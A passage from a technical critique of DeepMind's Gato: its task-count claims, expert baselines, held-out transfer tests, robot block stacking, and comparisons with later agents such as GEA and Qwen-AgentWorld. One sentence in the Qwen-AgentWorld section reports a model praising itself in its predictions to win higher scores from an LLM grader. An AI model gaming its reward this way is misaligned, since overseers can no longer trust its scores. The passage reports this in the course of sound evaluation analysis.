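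| DM Control Suite, images | 28 | 26.3% | MPO-based agent |

The plain average of the twelve scores is 65%. If each domain counts in proportion to its number of tasks, the average rises to

(46 × 93.2 + 254 × 91.4 + 45 × 87.0 + … + 28 × 26.3) / 542 ≈ 76%

DM Lab accounts for most of the difference, because it has 47% of the tasks in the table and the second-highest score. Without DM Lab, the weighted average is 62%.

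The table covers 542 tasks. It omits the real robot, the two sets of randomly altered bodies and a simulated playroom, which together make up 54 tasks. *A Generalist Agent* describes the test as covering every simulated control task, so the omitted simulated tasks presumably count towards the 450 that passed the threshold. If they do not, Gato passed it on 83% of the 542 tasks that DeepMind scored.

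The headline count also gives every task equal weight, so DM Lab has the same influence on it. Even if Gato cleared the threshold on all 254 DM Lab tasks, it must have done so on at least 196 of the other 341 simulated tasks, or about 57%. That is still a majority, but well below the headline figure of three quarters. The count also depends on the threshold. DeepMind's chart shows that Gato matched the expert outright on nearly 200 tasks, most of them in DM Lab.

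The two lowest scores come from domains where Gato plays from images. On the DM Control Suite, it scores much higher with joint readings (63.6%) than with images (26.3%). But the two versions were scored against different expert agents, which may account for part of the gap. Images alone cannot explain the low scores, because Gato also plays DM Lab and Procgen from images and scores higher there.

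### How good the experts were

In DM Lab, DeepMind trained one agent on 18 levels with procedurally generated layouts, then recorded it playing 237 other levels it had not trained on. (DeepMind kept one of the 255 levels out of Gato's training.) So on more than nine tenths of the DM Lab tasks, a score of 100% means matching an agent that had never practised the level.

Each of those 237 levels also has its own map, which hardly changes between episodes. Gato trained on recordings from nearly the same maps it later played, so it could do well by learning the route through each one, without becoming good at exploring mazes in general. The published results don't show how much this helped, because *A Generalist Agent* gives no human scores for DM Lab and no scores for agents trained on the individual levels. The 91.4% is good evidence that Gato could store and reproduce behaviour for 254 levels,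 but weaker evidence of skill at 3D navigation.

BabyAI's reference score, by contrast, is too high. In this domain the agent follows short written instructions in a grid of rooms. DeepMind took the reference score from the bot that comes with BabyAI, which uses information that players lack to compute optimal solutions. Gallouédec and colleagues, whose open model JAT learned from the same kind of bot, note that an agent that sees only part of the grid may not be able to reach the bot's score. Gato's 93.2% may therefore be close to the maximum for an agent with that limited view.

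The Atari experts were strong Muesli agents, which DeepMind trained for 200 million steps on each game. Gato averaged 30.9% of their scores on the standard set but still matched or beat the average human on 23 of the 51 games. Similarly, JAT reached 14.1% of the expert's score on Atari, which corresponds to 37.6% of human performance, and beat the average human on 21 of 57 games.

Even a strong set of experts can include weak ones. In the Atari game Asterix, the expert that Gallouédec and colleagues used averaged 3,700 points, while R2D2, the RL agent that DeepMind used as its Procgen expert, has reached 999,153. The same 3,000-point performance is worth about 81% measured against the weaker expert and 0.3% against R2D2, ignoring the small correction for random play. This is why Gallouédec and colleagues urged such caution in comparing their scores with Gato's.

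Gato scored 57.8% on the 28 further Atari games, nearly twice its score on the standard set. DeepMind randomized the mode and difficulty of these games at the start of each episode, which may have made them harder for the experts and so lowered the scores Gato was measured against. But Gato also trained on recordings of these games more than twice as often as on recordings of the standard games, and DeepMind ran no experiment to separate the two explanations.

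Nobody outside DeepMind can make the comparison for Procgen, a set of 16 games whose levels a program generates, because DeepMind did not publish its experts' scores. Szot and colleagues therefore left Gato out when they compared GEA with earlier work on these games. GEA reached 44.0% of its own expert's score, and the best earlier specialist in their comparison reached 25%. Gato's 60.8% is higher than both, but the three percentages are not all relative to the same scores.

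Training the experts took far more practice than the figures for Gato's own training suggest. DeepMind trained 79 Atari agents for 200 million steps each, or 15.8 billion steps in total. For Modular RL, it trained a separate agent for each of 38 bodies with each of 30 random seeds, or 1,140 training runs. *Gato's Generalisation*, a forum post from May 2022, cites this training as part of its case for seeing Gato as a way to distill many experts into one network. It notes that DQN learned each game with a quarter of the practice that one of Gato's Atari experts needed.

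### Comparisons with people and other systems

On some tasks, DeepMind could compare Gato with something other than its own experts. On Atari, Gato reached the average human score or better on 23 of the 51 standard games, including Pong, Tennis and Road Runner, and scored more than twice the human average on 11. This is an achievement for a network that was also learning to caption photographs and control robots. But a later passage of *A Generalist Agent* refers to "super-human performance on 23 games", although the human score is an average that many people could beat. *Gato's Generalisation* lists that passage among several that seem to show motivated reasoning.

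Hessel and colleagues' PopArt agent had a median of 110.7% of the human score, so it beat the human score on at least 29 of its 57 games, or 51%, compared with 45% for Gato. On Atari, Gato was therefore behind what a shared policy had done four years earlier. DeepMind suggested that more capacity or RL on recorded data might close the gap with the experts. It also trained a specialist on Atari alone, which beat the human score on 44 games.

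Gato succeeded on 75% of attempts at BossLevel, which DeepMind describes as the most difficult level in BabyAI. Two published systems, BabyAI 1.0 and BabyAI 1.1, had scored 77% and 90% after each trained on this level alone with a million demonstrations. DeepMind collected 100,000 episodes per level for Gato. Gato nearly matched BabyAI 1.0 with a tenth of the data for that level, though it also had recordings of 45 other levels that use the same grid and kind of instructions.

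Gato scored 75% on BossLevel, 74% on Unlock, 59% on GoToImpUnlock, and 80% or higher on all the other levels. *A Generalist Agent* reports the two lowest scores in a footnote. *Gato's Generalisation* objects to the way the main text singles out BossLevel, because a reader could easily take 75% for the lowest score.

On Meta-World, the simulated robot arm, Gato scored above half on 44 of 45 tasks, above 80% on 35 and above 90% on 3. These counts are difficult to reconcile with the reported average of 87.0%. If no task scored above 100%, the highest average they allow is

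(3 × 100 + 32 × 90 + 9 × 80 + 1 × 50) / 45 ≈ 87.8%

and reaching it would require nearly every task to sit at the very top of its range. One of the figures may use a different measure or contain a mistake. In either case Gato did well on most of these tasks, and the result on the 50% line is not in doubt.

With joint readings as input, Gato averaged 63.6% on the 30 tasks of the DM Control Suite, but few of its individual scores were near that average. It scored above 80% on 18 tasks, between 50% and 80% on three, and no higher than 50% on the other nine, so it had mostly either learned a task well or fallen well short of the expert.

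The table gives a rough comparison between Gato and GEA, a later generalist agent that Szot and colleagues trained with text instructions and images. Gato's scores are the figures quoted in their paper.

| Domain | GEA (2024) | Gato (2022) | Difference in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | 94.7% | 87.0% | GEA sees only images, with no simulator state |
| BabyAI | 91.1% | 93.2% | GEA trained on about a hundredth as many demonstrations |
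| Atari | 32.7% | 31% | GEA's average covers 44 games |

GEA started from a model with about seven billion parameters, already trained on images and language, but reached only 33% of expert performance on Atari by imitation. Szot and colleagues report 85% for Multi-Game Decision Transformer, a model that trained on Atari alone and learned from recorded rewards as well as actions. The two percentages are measured against different experts, so a small gap would mean little. But this gap is large enough to suggest that the learning method mattered a great deal, and that pure imitation was a poor way to learn Atari even for a larger, pretrained network.

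### Dialogue and captions

*A Generalist Agent* gives sample outputs, but no score, for what Gato learned from its text and image datasets. For captions, DeepMind showed Gato photographs from outside its training data and printed the first three captions for each, without picking the best. Some are fluent, such as "A man surfing in the ocean as the sun sets". Another, "three giraffes some brown and green grass some bushes", lists what is in the picture without forming a sentence.

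The chat samples, which DeepMind picked by hand, are weaker. When asked for a poem, Gato replied that it didn't know exactly what to write. In one sample it correctly named Paris as the capital of France, but Malay Mail, citing TechCrunch, reported that it could also answer Marseille. DeepMind called these abilities rudimentary and said the replies were usually relevant but often superficial or factually wrong.

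Two of the datasets, VQAv2 and OKVQA, consist of questions about images with reference answers, so DeepMind could have measured Gato's accuracy on them. It reported no accuracy for either, and readers therefore cannot tell how far Gato was from the image-and-text models of 2022. The count of Gato's training tasks includes eight language and vision tasks, but none of them could add to the 450.

### What the count supports

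The count does support the claim that one network can hold several hundred control skills at once. DeepMind could not be sure of this beforehand, because earlier shared networks had done badly on as few as eight Atari games. Gato reached at least half of the expert's score on about three quarters of its simulated tasks, and its average was above half in ten of the twelve domains in the table. Leaving out DM Lab would change the exact share of tasks but not the overall result.

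The task count alone is not evidence that sharing weights gave a more compact or efficient solution than separate experts. *Gato's Generalisation* raises the question of how many parameters the experts had, compared with Gato, and how much computation each needed per step, a comparison that *A Generalist Agent* does not make. The post estimates that DQN needed little more than a million parameters for each Atari game. At that size, 596 separate networks would have about 700 million parameters in total, fewer than Gato's 1.18 billion. This is only a rough guide, because the real experts may have been larger. *One Model, Hundreds of Tasks* likewise treats one large network's ability to do the work of 600 small ones as the less interesting part of the result.

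The 450 tasks do not test the second half of DeepMind's hypothesis, that Gato could adapt to new tasks, because Gato had trained on all of them. Gato could have produced the same count by storing 596 unrelated skills.

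## Transfer to tasks Gato had not seen

To test whether Gato could learn new tasks from little data, DeepMind left four tasks out of Gato's pretraining data and then fine-tuned the network on a few demonstrations of each. In cartpole swing-up, from the DM Control Suite, a cart moves back and forth to swing a hinged pole upright. In Meta-World's assembly task, a robot arm fits a ring over a peg. In the DM Lab task, a 3D game, the player collects green apples first and then a gold one. In Atari's Boxing, two fighters seen from above score points by landing punches. The network receives numerical readings in the first two tasks and images in the other two.

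### How DeepMind ran the test

DeepMind compared four versions of the same network. It pretrained the first on all of Gato's data except the four held-out tasks, the second only on data from the held-out task's own domain (for Boxing, other Atari games), and the third only on text and images, with no control data. The fourth started from random weights, with no pretraining. Because the comparison required pretraining several new networks, DeepMind gave them 364 million parameters each, less than a third of Gato's 1.18 billion.

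For each task, DeepMind took the expert's 2,000 best episodes and drew 1,000 of them at random. It then drew 100 from those 1,000, 10 from the 100, and 5, 3 and 1 in the same way. It did this three times, which gave 18 sets of demonstrations per task. With four tasks and four versions of the network, that made 288 fine-tuning runs.

Each run lasted 10,000 updates on batches of 64 sequences, or about 655 million tokens. An average Atari episode in Gato's dataset has about 20,000 tokens, so a network trained on one episode would process it about 33,000 times, and a network trained on 1,000 episodes would process each about 33 times.

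### Results on the four tasks

| Held-out task | All data | Same domain only | Text and images only | No pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole swing-up | Best | Second | No better than no pretraining | Level with text and images |
| Assembly | Best, by a small margin | Second | Worse than no pretraining | Third |
| Apple game | Close to the maximum | Close to the maximum | Better than no pretraining | Worst |
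| Boxing | Worse than no pretraining | Worse than no pretraining | Worse than no pretraining | Best |

The cartpole results came closest to what DeepMind had hoped for. Pretraining on other DM Control Suite tasks helped, and adding all the other domains helped more. The order was the same on assembly, where the network pretrained on all the data led by less, but at every number of demonstrations. Pretraining only on text and images did not help on cartpole and hurt performance on assembly, neither of which involves images or text.

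In the apple game, the highest possible reward is 19. Pretraining on DM Lab alone brought the network close to that, so adding the other domains could barely improve the result. Pretraining on text and images alone did help here. Reed and colleagues suggest that this is because DM Lab's scenes, though simulated, look fairly natural, so learning from captioned photographs could transfer to them.

The network that started from random weights beat every pretrained network on Boxing, including the one pretrained on other Atari games. Boxing is an easy game for a neural network, and even the much smaller JAT nearly matched its expert. Pretraining therefore had little room to help, but that does not explain why it hurt performance.

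### Why a demonstration in the prompt was not enough

DeepMind would have preferred to adapt Gato to a new task by including a demonstration in its prompt, as people do with large language models, without changing its weights. But prompts had not clearly helped in new environments, and DeepMind attributed this to the short context window.

Dividing the number of tokens in each dataset by its number of episodes shows how little of a demonstration fits.

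| Domain | Tokens in an average recorded episode | Share that fits into 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DM Control Suite, joint readings | 57,000 | 1.8% |
| Meta-World | 36,000 | 2.9% |
| Atari, standard games | 20,000 | 5.2% |
| DM Lab | 12,000 | 8.7% |

For cartpole, the default prompt would cover roughly the first 2% of an episode, so it may end before the pole is upright. DeepMind attributed this limitation to its chips' memory and the length of the demonstrations, and did not test a longer context window.

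A longer context window might not have been enough, because in pretraining the prompt only had to identify a task that the network was also learning through its weights. In *Gato's Generalisation*, Oliver Sourbut writes that, as far as he knows, techniques that prompt with a completed task work only when the goal closely resembles goals from training. He thinks this could be useful in a factory, where the same job comes with small changes in appearance, but regards it as separate from general ability.

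### How much the test can show

Four tasks are a small sample, and each domain supplied only one. If DeepMind had held out a different Atari game, the result might have been the opposite. Sourbut asked for more held-out tasks, especially Atari games.

He also objected to DeepMind's introductory question for the experiment, whether Gato could solve "a completely new task". Each held-out task uses the same simulator as some of the pretraining tasks. The all-data network had been trained to use Meta-World's arm on 45 other tasks before assembly, and DM Lab's controls on 254 other levels before the apple game. Sourbut wrote that success on a task outside all of Gato's domains would have changed his mind substantially.

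DeepMind's scoring method makes every number somewhat too high. It tested the network on 10 episodes after every 100 updates, averaged each five consecutive tests, and reported the highest of these averages. If a network succeeds half the time and further training has no effect, the standard error over 50 episodes is about 7 percentage points. A run contains 20 separate groups of 50 episodes, and the best of 20 such averages lies about 1.87 standard errors above the true value, so the reported score would be about 63% instead of 50%. This raises the scores of all four versions, so it should not change their order where the gaps are large, but it is more likely to do so on assembly, where the lead is narrow.

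This procedure also used 100 × 10 = 1,000 live episodes per run to find the best moment to stop training, even when the network learned from only one demonstration. That is practical in a simulator, but someone with ten recordings of a new machine could not do it. DeepMind had no easy substitute, because it found that loss on held-out recordings poorly predicted the score in actual play.

The comparison with random weights has a problem too. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was 0.00001 throughout fine-tuning, a twentieth of the peak rate this network used in pretraining. A low rate helps preserve what a network learned in pretraining, but it slows training from scratch. The appendix gives one set of fine-tuning settings for all models, so the untrained network was probably trained with settings that suited the others. If so, the test exaggerates how much pretraining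 helped on cartpole, assembly and the apple game, and the untrained network's win on Boxing is more surprising.

Each score comes from a single pretrained model because repeating the pretraining would have cost too much. DeepMind did average over the three draws of demonstrations, and it found no statistically significant differences when it compared several models on parts of its benchmarks.

### Competing explanations

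Reed and colleagues attributed the Boxing result to the game's images, which look very different from the rest of the training data. This is plausible for the network that had seen only text and photographs, but less satisfying for the one pretrained on dozens of other Atari games. That network did worse than one starting from random weights, which implies that Atari games differ so much from each other that practice on many of them is poor preparation for the next. Rusu and colleagues had reported large differences of this kind in 2016, and the Gato paper cites their work.

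Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, blamed the simulators in an online discussion of Atari transfer, arguing that Atari games vary too little to force a network to learn general features. If a game always draws an enemy in the same way, the network can recognise it by a shortcut that works only in that game. In CoinRun, one of the Procgen games, researchers had found recognisable visual features only for things the level generator randomised. Photographs vary in many ways at once, which rules out most shortcuts, and networks trained on them often transfer well. This account fits the apple game, where pretraining on text and images helped, but it fits Boxing less well because the same pretraining hurt there.

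The pseudonymous writer gwern thinks that network size is the main factor and that interference between tasks is a weakness of small networks. PopArt had needed careful engineering to avoid this interference, whereas DeepMind trained Gato on hundreds of tasks at once with no special measures. If gwern is right, pretraining might have helped a larger network on Boxing too. The held-out test cannot show whether this is true, because DeepMind ran it with only one size of network, which was smaller than Gato itself.

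Sourbut suggested that fine-tuning is fast when pretraining included closely related tasks, slow when it did not, and slower still when the pretraining tasks were unrelated enough to be a distraction. This explanation needs no claim about simulators or model size. DeepMind's plot of the network's internal activations, averaged for each of 11 tasks, is consistent with it. Cartpole swing-up, which the network had never trained on, landed next to another DM Control Suite task. In a separate test with a simulated robot arm, a network pretrained only on block stacking adapted better than one pretrained on everything.

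Two of the four results fit poorly with Sourbut's view. On cartpole, adding data from other domains to data from the DM Control Suite improved the result. The extra benefit may have come from Modular RL, whose simulated walkers and hoppers are also bodies driven by joint torques, in which case the useful data was closely related to the task. DeepMind did not test which domains helped. The apple game result is harder to explain, because captioned photographs have no obvious connection with foraging in a 3D world. Sourbut suspected that nearly all of this benefit came from the part of the network that processes images, and proposed checking this by pretraining on control tasks without images.

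He also raised the possibility that some of the apparent transfer is only "burn in". Random weights are hard to train at first, and training on almost anything moves them into a range where they learn faster. A pretrained network could then beat an untrained one without having learned anything useful for the task. Burn in cannot explain the gains on cartpole and assembly. The network pretrained on text and images had also been burned in, yet it did no better than random weights on cartpole and worse on assembly.

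### Five new Atari games

*Multi-Game Decision Transformers* (Lee, Nachum and colleagues, 2022), which appeared the same month as Gato, was a better test of transfer between Atari games. It pretrained a single transformer on 41 games and held out five, chosen to cover different kinds of game. Alien and Ms. Pac-Man are mazes, Pong involves tracking a ball, Space Invaders is a vertical shooter and Star Gunner is a horizontal one.

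The largest network Lee and colleagues trained had 200 million parameters, a little over half the size of the one in DeepMind's held-out test. It saw only four frames at a time, or 156 tokens. The recordings came from DQN agents at every stage of learning, with 100 million steps for each game. Lee and colleagues did not filter out the bad play.

Learning from bad play requires some way to avoid copying it. As in the original Decision Transformer, the network ties its actions to the total reward still to come, but here nobody has to supply a target. The network first predicts how likely each possible total R is, given the screen. It then draws a total using the weight

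log P(R | history) + κ · (R − R_low) / (R_high − R_low), with κ = 10, R_low = −20 and R_high = 100

and chooses an action that goes with that total. The second term favours high totals. Because the range is 120 wide, a total that is 12 points higher gets e ≈ 2.7 times as much weight. The first term keeps the choice realistic, since a total that the network considers impossible stays impossible.

On the 41 training games, this network reached 126% of the human score, averaged over the middle half of the games, compared with 101% for the recordings it learned from. On 31 of the games, it also beat a version that only imitated the recordings.

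For each held-out game, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned the Decision Transformer on one million steps of unfiltered play, about 1% of the data it had seen from each training game. They trained four other pretrained networks and one network without pretraining on the same steps. Every pretrained network beat the one without pretraining, and the Decision Transformer came first on all five games. Its results also improved as its size increased from 10 to 40 to 200 million parameters.

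The network without pretraining in this comparison was a convolutional network rather than a transformer, and it learned by conservative Q-learning (CQL), a method that estimates the value of each action from recordings. The Decision Transformer's lead over it therefore combines the effects of pretraining and a different method. But one of the four other pretrained networks also used CQL and beat its counterpart without pretraining, so pretraining did help when the method stayed the same.

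This result is hard to reconcile with the simplest versions of the explanations for Boxing. The games were as different from each other as Atari games generally are, the simulator was just as uniform, and the network was smaller than DeepMind's, yet pretraining helped on all five. The improvement with size supports gwern's view, though the networks trained with CQL, a different learning method, became sharply worse at the new games when Lee and colleagues made them larger.

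The pretraining task also affected transfer. Two of the alternatives, CPC and BERT, had learned only to represent the game screens, not which actions to take. They did worse than the Decision Transformer, and Lee and colleagues concluded that good representations alone are not enough for transfer. However, the experiment included no network that used pure imitation for both pretraining and fine-tuning, so it did not test Gato's own training method on new games.

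Lee and colleagues also cautioned that all Atari games share one screen format and one set of buttons. They tested transfer to new games on the same console and left open whether the result would hold across domains as different as Gato's.

### Whether other domains help

Szot and colleagues tested this with their agent GEA. They trained a small version, with about half a billion parameters, on each domain's data separately and on data from all domains together. The test domains were all part of the training data, unlike DeepMind's four tasks, and only the house, background, instruction or level was new. The experiment therefore measures what data from other domains adds when an agent already has some data for the task.

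The scores below are success rates in percent, except the Procgen scores, which are percentages of an expert's score. In Habitat Pick, a mobile robot has to pick up a named object in an unfamiliar house. CALVIN is a set of tabletop tasks for a simulated arm, and AndroidControl is a set of tasks in phone apps.

| Test | Own domain's data | All domains | All domains, average of three other runs | All domains, no image or text pretraining |
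|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habitat Pick | 54.5 | 57.0 | 49.5 | 9.0 |
| CALVIN | 35.5 | 48.0 | 43.8 | 0.0 |
| Procgen | 23.7 | 24.5 | 27.2 | 7.4 |
| AndroidControl | 48.9 | 50.5 | 49.2 | 14.1 |
| BabyAI | 82.1 | 84.7 | 81.7 | 44.4 |

Szot and colleagues concluded from the first two columns of scores that training on all the data helps everywhere. The column of averages comes from an appendix, where they repeated the all-domain training with three random seeds to see how much the results vary. By those averages, the gain on CALVIN is still large and Procgen's gain is bigger, but the gains on AndroidControl and BabyAI nearly disappear and Habitat Pick gets worse. The networks trained on a single domain had only one run each, so some of these gains and losses are noise. Only CALVIN's gain is clearly larger than the noise. CALVIN is a robot manipulation benchmark, and GEA's training data contains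 a great deal of robot manipulation, so Sourbut's reading would predict this gain.

They also trained the network on every pair of these five domains. Performance on CALVIN and Procgen improved a lot when they were paired with other domains, and performance on AndroidControl improved a little when it was paired with Procgen. Performance on Habitat Pick and BabyAI got worse in several of their pairings. So negative transfer like DeepMind saw on Boxing still occurred in 2024, in a network that had started from a pretrained model.

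The last column shows a much larger effect. Without any pretraining on images and text, the same architecture failed completely on CALVIN and reached 9% on Habitat Pick. Szot and colleagues then tried pretraining only the part that processes images or only the part that processes language. Pretraining the image part alone brought Procgen to 24.5%, the same as the full pretrained model, and Habitat Pick to 34.5%. Pretraining the language part alone barely helped on either. This supports Sourbut's guess that image processing accounts for most of what carries over from pictures and text to control, at least in tasks played from images. CALVIN needed both parts, since pretraining only the image part gave 13.0%, against 48.0% for the full pretrained model.

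RL in a simulator helped more than adding domains. On Habitat Pick, it raised the small model from 57% to 83%, although the model had already learned from 50,000 successful demonstrations. Szot and colleagues also tried two less demanding alternatives, in which the agent collected 10,000 attempts and then either imitated the successful ones or learned from all of them by offline RL, which uses recorded rewards without further practice. Both made the agent worse. RL also needed the imitation stage first, because a model that went straight to RL never caught up with one that had only imitated.

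GEA's RL stage covered Habitat Pick, Procgen and a household planning task. GEA improved on all three, but its Atari average fell from 40.3% to 32.7%, even though Szot and colleagues kept training it on the original demonstrations throughout. They suggest practising with RL on every domain that has a fast simulator.

### Learning to predict what an environment does

Gato learned only to choose actions. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, instead trained language models as world models, which predict what an environment will return after an action. For example, given the history of a terminal session and the next command, the model has to write what the terminal would print.

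To see whether this skill carries over, the team took a 35-billion-parameter model with general language training but no training as a world model. They trained it by RL on terminal sessions alone and tested its predictions in four domains. A language model scored each prediction against the real output for format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and completeness, on a scale from 0 to 100.

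| Domain | Before | After RL on terminal sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal | 32.8 | 47.0 |
| Software engineering | 52.0 | 63.5 |
| Web search | 20.2 | 32.0 |
| Calls to external tools | 53.5 | 58.5 |

Web search improved by 11.8 points, nearly as much as the terminal itself, although search results look nothing like terminal output. The Qwen team concluded that the model had learned general facts about how environments respond, such as how errors spread from one step to the next.

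The gains in the other domains may also have a less ambitious explanation. They appeared within the first ten training steps, which is very little time to learn how search engines behave. The model had already been trained on enormous amounts of code, web pages and documentation, and RL may mainly have taught it to use that knowledge to imitate an environment. The training reward also used the same five criteria as the test, so the model could improve in every domain by learning what kinds of predictions score well. The team had seen a crude form of this during training, when a model began praising itself in its predictions to get higher scores, and they added checks against it.

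Training the same starting model to predict single responses also made it a better agent. The team gave it no practice at using tools and no further training before testing it on seven agent benchmarks, and it improved on all of them. Its success rate on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, rose from 33.3% to 39.6%. On the three benchmarks from domains that the world-model training had not covered, its scores rose by 9 to 11 points.

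For example, in one Terminal-Bench task, the agent had to set up a mailing list, but the mail server kept rejecting the list's address as an unknown recipient. Before the training, the model assumed that the server decides where to route a message before it checks the recipient, and it kept changing the routing until time ran out. After the training, it correctly predicted that the check comes first, added the address to the list of known recipients and solved the task. Across the benchmark, the share of such predictions that were correct rose from 69.9% to 78.3%.

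Gato's designers left the prediction of observations to future work, and the Qwen team's result is evidence that it can help substantially. It is not yet clear how much of the gain comes from prediction itself, because the team compared the trained model with the same model before training, and did not include one given the same amount of RL on another kind of problem.

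## The robot arm

Stacking blocks with a robot arm was the only one of Gato's 604 tasks that took place in the physical world. Recordings from the real arm and from a simulated copy each made up 1.33% of a training batch. DeepMind nevertheless limited the size of the whole network so that Gato could run fast enough to control the arm.

### The stacking benchmark

Lee, Devin and colleagues designed the test at DeepMind and described it in *Beyond Pick-and-Place* (2021). A basket in front of the arm holds a red, a green and a blue block. The arm has 20 seconds to put the red block on the blue one, with the green block serving as a distraction and an obstacle. An attempt succeeds only if the red block is on the blue one when time runs out. The network receives images from two cameras and the arm's joint readings, but it must infer the blocks' positions from the images.

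Earlier stacking research had mostly used cubes. Lee and colleagues 3D-printed 152 shapes, each made by giving a cube more sides, tapering it, making it lean or stretching it. They chose five sets of three blocks for testing, each difficult in its own way. The task is hard even for people. Four outsiders who steered a simulated arm with a game pad succeeded in 46.6% of attempts.

The benchmark has two tests, both using the same five sets of shapes. In the test on unseen shapes, the agent trains only on other shapes. In the test on known shapes, it may also train on the five sets.

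The recordings used to train Gato for the first test came from an agent that had learned to stack blocks in simulation alone. An RL agent that could read the exact positions of the blocks learned the task, and then a second network, which had only the camera images and joint readings, learned to copy that agent. Random changes to the simulation's appearance and physics prepared the second network for the real arm. DeepMind ran the second network on the training shapes and gave Gato 387,000 successful episodes from simulation and about 15,000 from the real robot.

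### Results on unseen and known shapes

DeepMind compared Gato with BC-IMP, a network from the 2021 paper that had learned only this task, by imitating successful episodes on the real robot. All scores are success rates on the real arm.

| Test set | Main difficulty | Unseen shapes: Gato | Unseen shapes: BC-IMP | Known shapes: Gato | Known shapes: BC-IMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Red block slips if gripped by its slanted sides | 24.5% | 23% | 58% | 75.6% |
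| 2 | Blue block may need flipping first | 33% | 39.3% | 57.6% | 60.8% |
| 3 | Long red block has to balance | 50.5% | 39.3% | 78.5% | 70.8% |
| 4 | Blocks have to line up precisely | 76.5% | 77.5% | 89% | 87.8% |
| 5 | Red block rolls off easily | 66.5% | 66% | 95.1% | 78.3% |
| Average | | 50.2% | 49% | 75.6% | 74.6% |

Gato made 200 attempts with each of five sets of unseen shapes, or 1,000 in total, so its average has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. Its 1.2-point lead is therefore a statistical tie, which is still a good result for a generalist.

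The two networks learned from different data, however. BC-IMP trained on about 14,000 successful episodes from an early version of the stacking agent, which scored only 32.6% on the test sets. Gato trained on episodes from a better agent, as well as the simulated episodes. The best agent of this kind in the 2021 paper scored 51.9% on the real robot without training on any real-robot data, so Gato performed about as well as the kind of agent it had learned from.

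DeepMind also left a stronger competitor out of the comparison. Lee and colleagues had trained a second network, CRR-IMP, by offline RL, which can learn from failed attempts too. It reached 55.6% on unseen shapes and 81.6% on known ones, ahead of Gato on both. Comparing Gato with BC-IMP makes sense as a test between two networks trained by imitation, but it does not show that Gato matched the best available method.

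The 75.6% result on known shapes comes from an earlier version of Gato than the one that produced the headline count of 450 tasks. The earlier version had a different image encoder and lacked the position markers described above, and DeepMind trained it on data that included the test shapes. DeepMind changed the design after it decided to concentrate on unseen shapes. In *RoboCat*, Bousmalis, Vezzani and colleagues (2023) later compared the systems on the same robots under identical conditions and put Gato at 78% and BC-IMP at 79%.

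### Fine-tuning on the test shapes

DeepMind next fine-tuned Gato on recordings of the five test sets. With 10 episodes, Gato matched what *A Generalist Agent* calls the expert. With 100 to 1,000 episodes, it did better than the expert, and with 5,000 its performance fell slightly.

Here the "expert" is the agent that recorded the episodes. It had never trained on the test shapes, so the term means something weaker than it does for Gato's other tasks. The experiment follows *How to Spend Your Robot Time* (Lee, Devin and colleagues, 2022), which is about improving such an agent when time on the robot is limited. The agent in that paper averaged 57.6% on the real robot and 58.8% in simulation, where an agent that had trained on the five sets averaged 75.3%.

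If Gato's expert was the same agent, as appears likely, ten episodes closed a gap of only about 7 points, since Gato already scored 50.2% without fine-tuning. Ten episodes is still very little data. A robot records 1,000 in just under a day, so ten take about a quarter of an hour.

Gato could do better than the expert because, for this experiment, DeepMind kept the failed attempts in the training data and gave the network each episode's score as an input, much as Decision Transformer does. A network trained this way can imitate the expert's better attempts more closely than the average ones.

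The chart of these results also shows an "upper bound", an offline RL agent trained on 35,000 episodes of the test shapes. The agent that Lee and colleagues trained on that many episodes averaged 70.2%. Another method averaged 77.9% with the same number of episodes by letting the learning network itself practice for 10,000 of them, so the "upper bound" was not a true ceiling. One robot takes about five weeks to collect 35,000 episodes. Gato's advantage was that it needed little new data, but the comparison leaves out the effort of collecting the recordings it had already learned from.

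### Blue on green

In all the stacking data used to pretrain Gato, the arm put red on blue. DeepMind then tested a new goal, stacking the blue block on the green one, using the first test set. People spent 2 hours and 45 minutes recording 500 demonstrations on the real robot with a 3D mouse, and DeepMind fine-tuned Gato on them. The fine-tuned Gato succeeded on 60% of its attempts. A network trained from random weights to imitate the blue-on-green data succeeded once in 200 attempts (0.5%). It usually moved towards the blue block and sometimes put it on the green one, but almost never achieved a stable stack.

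The difference shows that pretraining helped a great deal, but not whether the variety of the data mattered. Gato had already been trained on hundreds of thousands of stacking episodes, thousands of them on this arm, as well as on Atari games, mazes, web pages and captions. DeepMind also added simulated blue-on-green demonstrations to Gato's fine-tuning data, at 10% of the mix, because they improved the result.

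An experiment in Appendix I of *A Generalist Agent* comes closer to answering this. DeepMind pretrained versions of the 364-million-parameter network on different data, then fine-tuned each on the usual red-on-blue task in simulation, with unseen shapes. The network pretrained only on stacking data did best overall. It matched the offline RL agent after one fine-tuning episode and beat it after more. Even the network pretrained only on DM Control Suite data, which contained no block stacking, did better than the one pretrained on all the data before fine-tuning, and again after a lot of it.

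DeepMind concluded that Gato may not be using what it learned from text when it adapts to robot tasks. The experiment used a smaller network, a simulator and the familiar goal, so it is not conclusive about the blue-on-green result. But it makes the simplest explanation more likely, which is that Gato learned blue on green quickly because it already knew how to grip and stack blocks with this arm.

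### The speed limit

A simulator pauses while the network computes an action, but a real block keeps falling. The stacking robot takes a new command 20 times a second, so the network has 0.05 seconds to compute each one.

DeepMind made two changes to get Gato close to this limit. It cut the context to a single time step, so that each decision required much less computation. It also changed the training so that the network could output a whole action in one pass. A stacking action consists of five numbers: three for the gripper's movement through space, one for its rotation and one for opening or closing it. These would normally take five passes. For the robot, DeepMind replaced the action tokens in the training input with zeros, so that no number depended on the ones before it.

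Even with these changes, the 1.18-billion-parameter network took about 0.01 seconds too long on the robot's graphics card, an Nvidia RTX 3090. A much larger Gato could not have controlled the arm on that hardware. The most time-critical task limits the size of a generalist with one set of weights, so the cap also applied to captioning and Atari, which did not require it. DeepMind accepted the cap and expected better hardware to raise it.

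Later robot systems have got around the limit in other ways. Google's RT-2 ran its largest model, with 55 billion parameters, on a cloud service that sent commands to the robot. The robot received only one to three commands a second, which was enough for picking up objects in a kitchen. A policy that predicts 32 steps at once can control a robot that takes 20 steps a second by running once every 1.6 seconds, but it reacts more slowly to unexpected events.

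### RoboCat: Gato's design with robot data

In 2023 DeepMind built RoboCat, a robot system with Gato's architecture and number of parameters. Several of Gato's authors worked on it. DeepMind trained it on 240 robot-arm tasks, some in simulation and some on real machines, such as stacking, lifting fruit and putting gears on pegs. Unlike Gato, it did not learn to play Atari games, chat or caption images.

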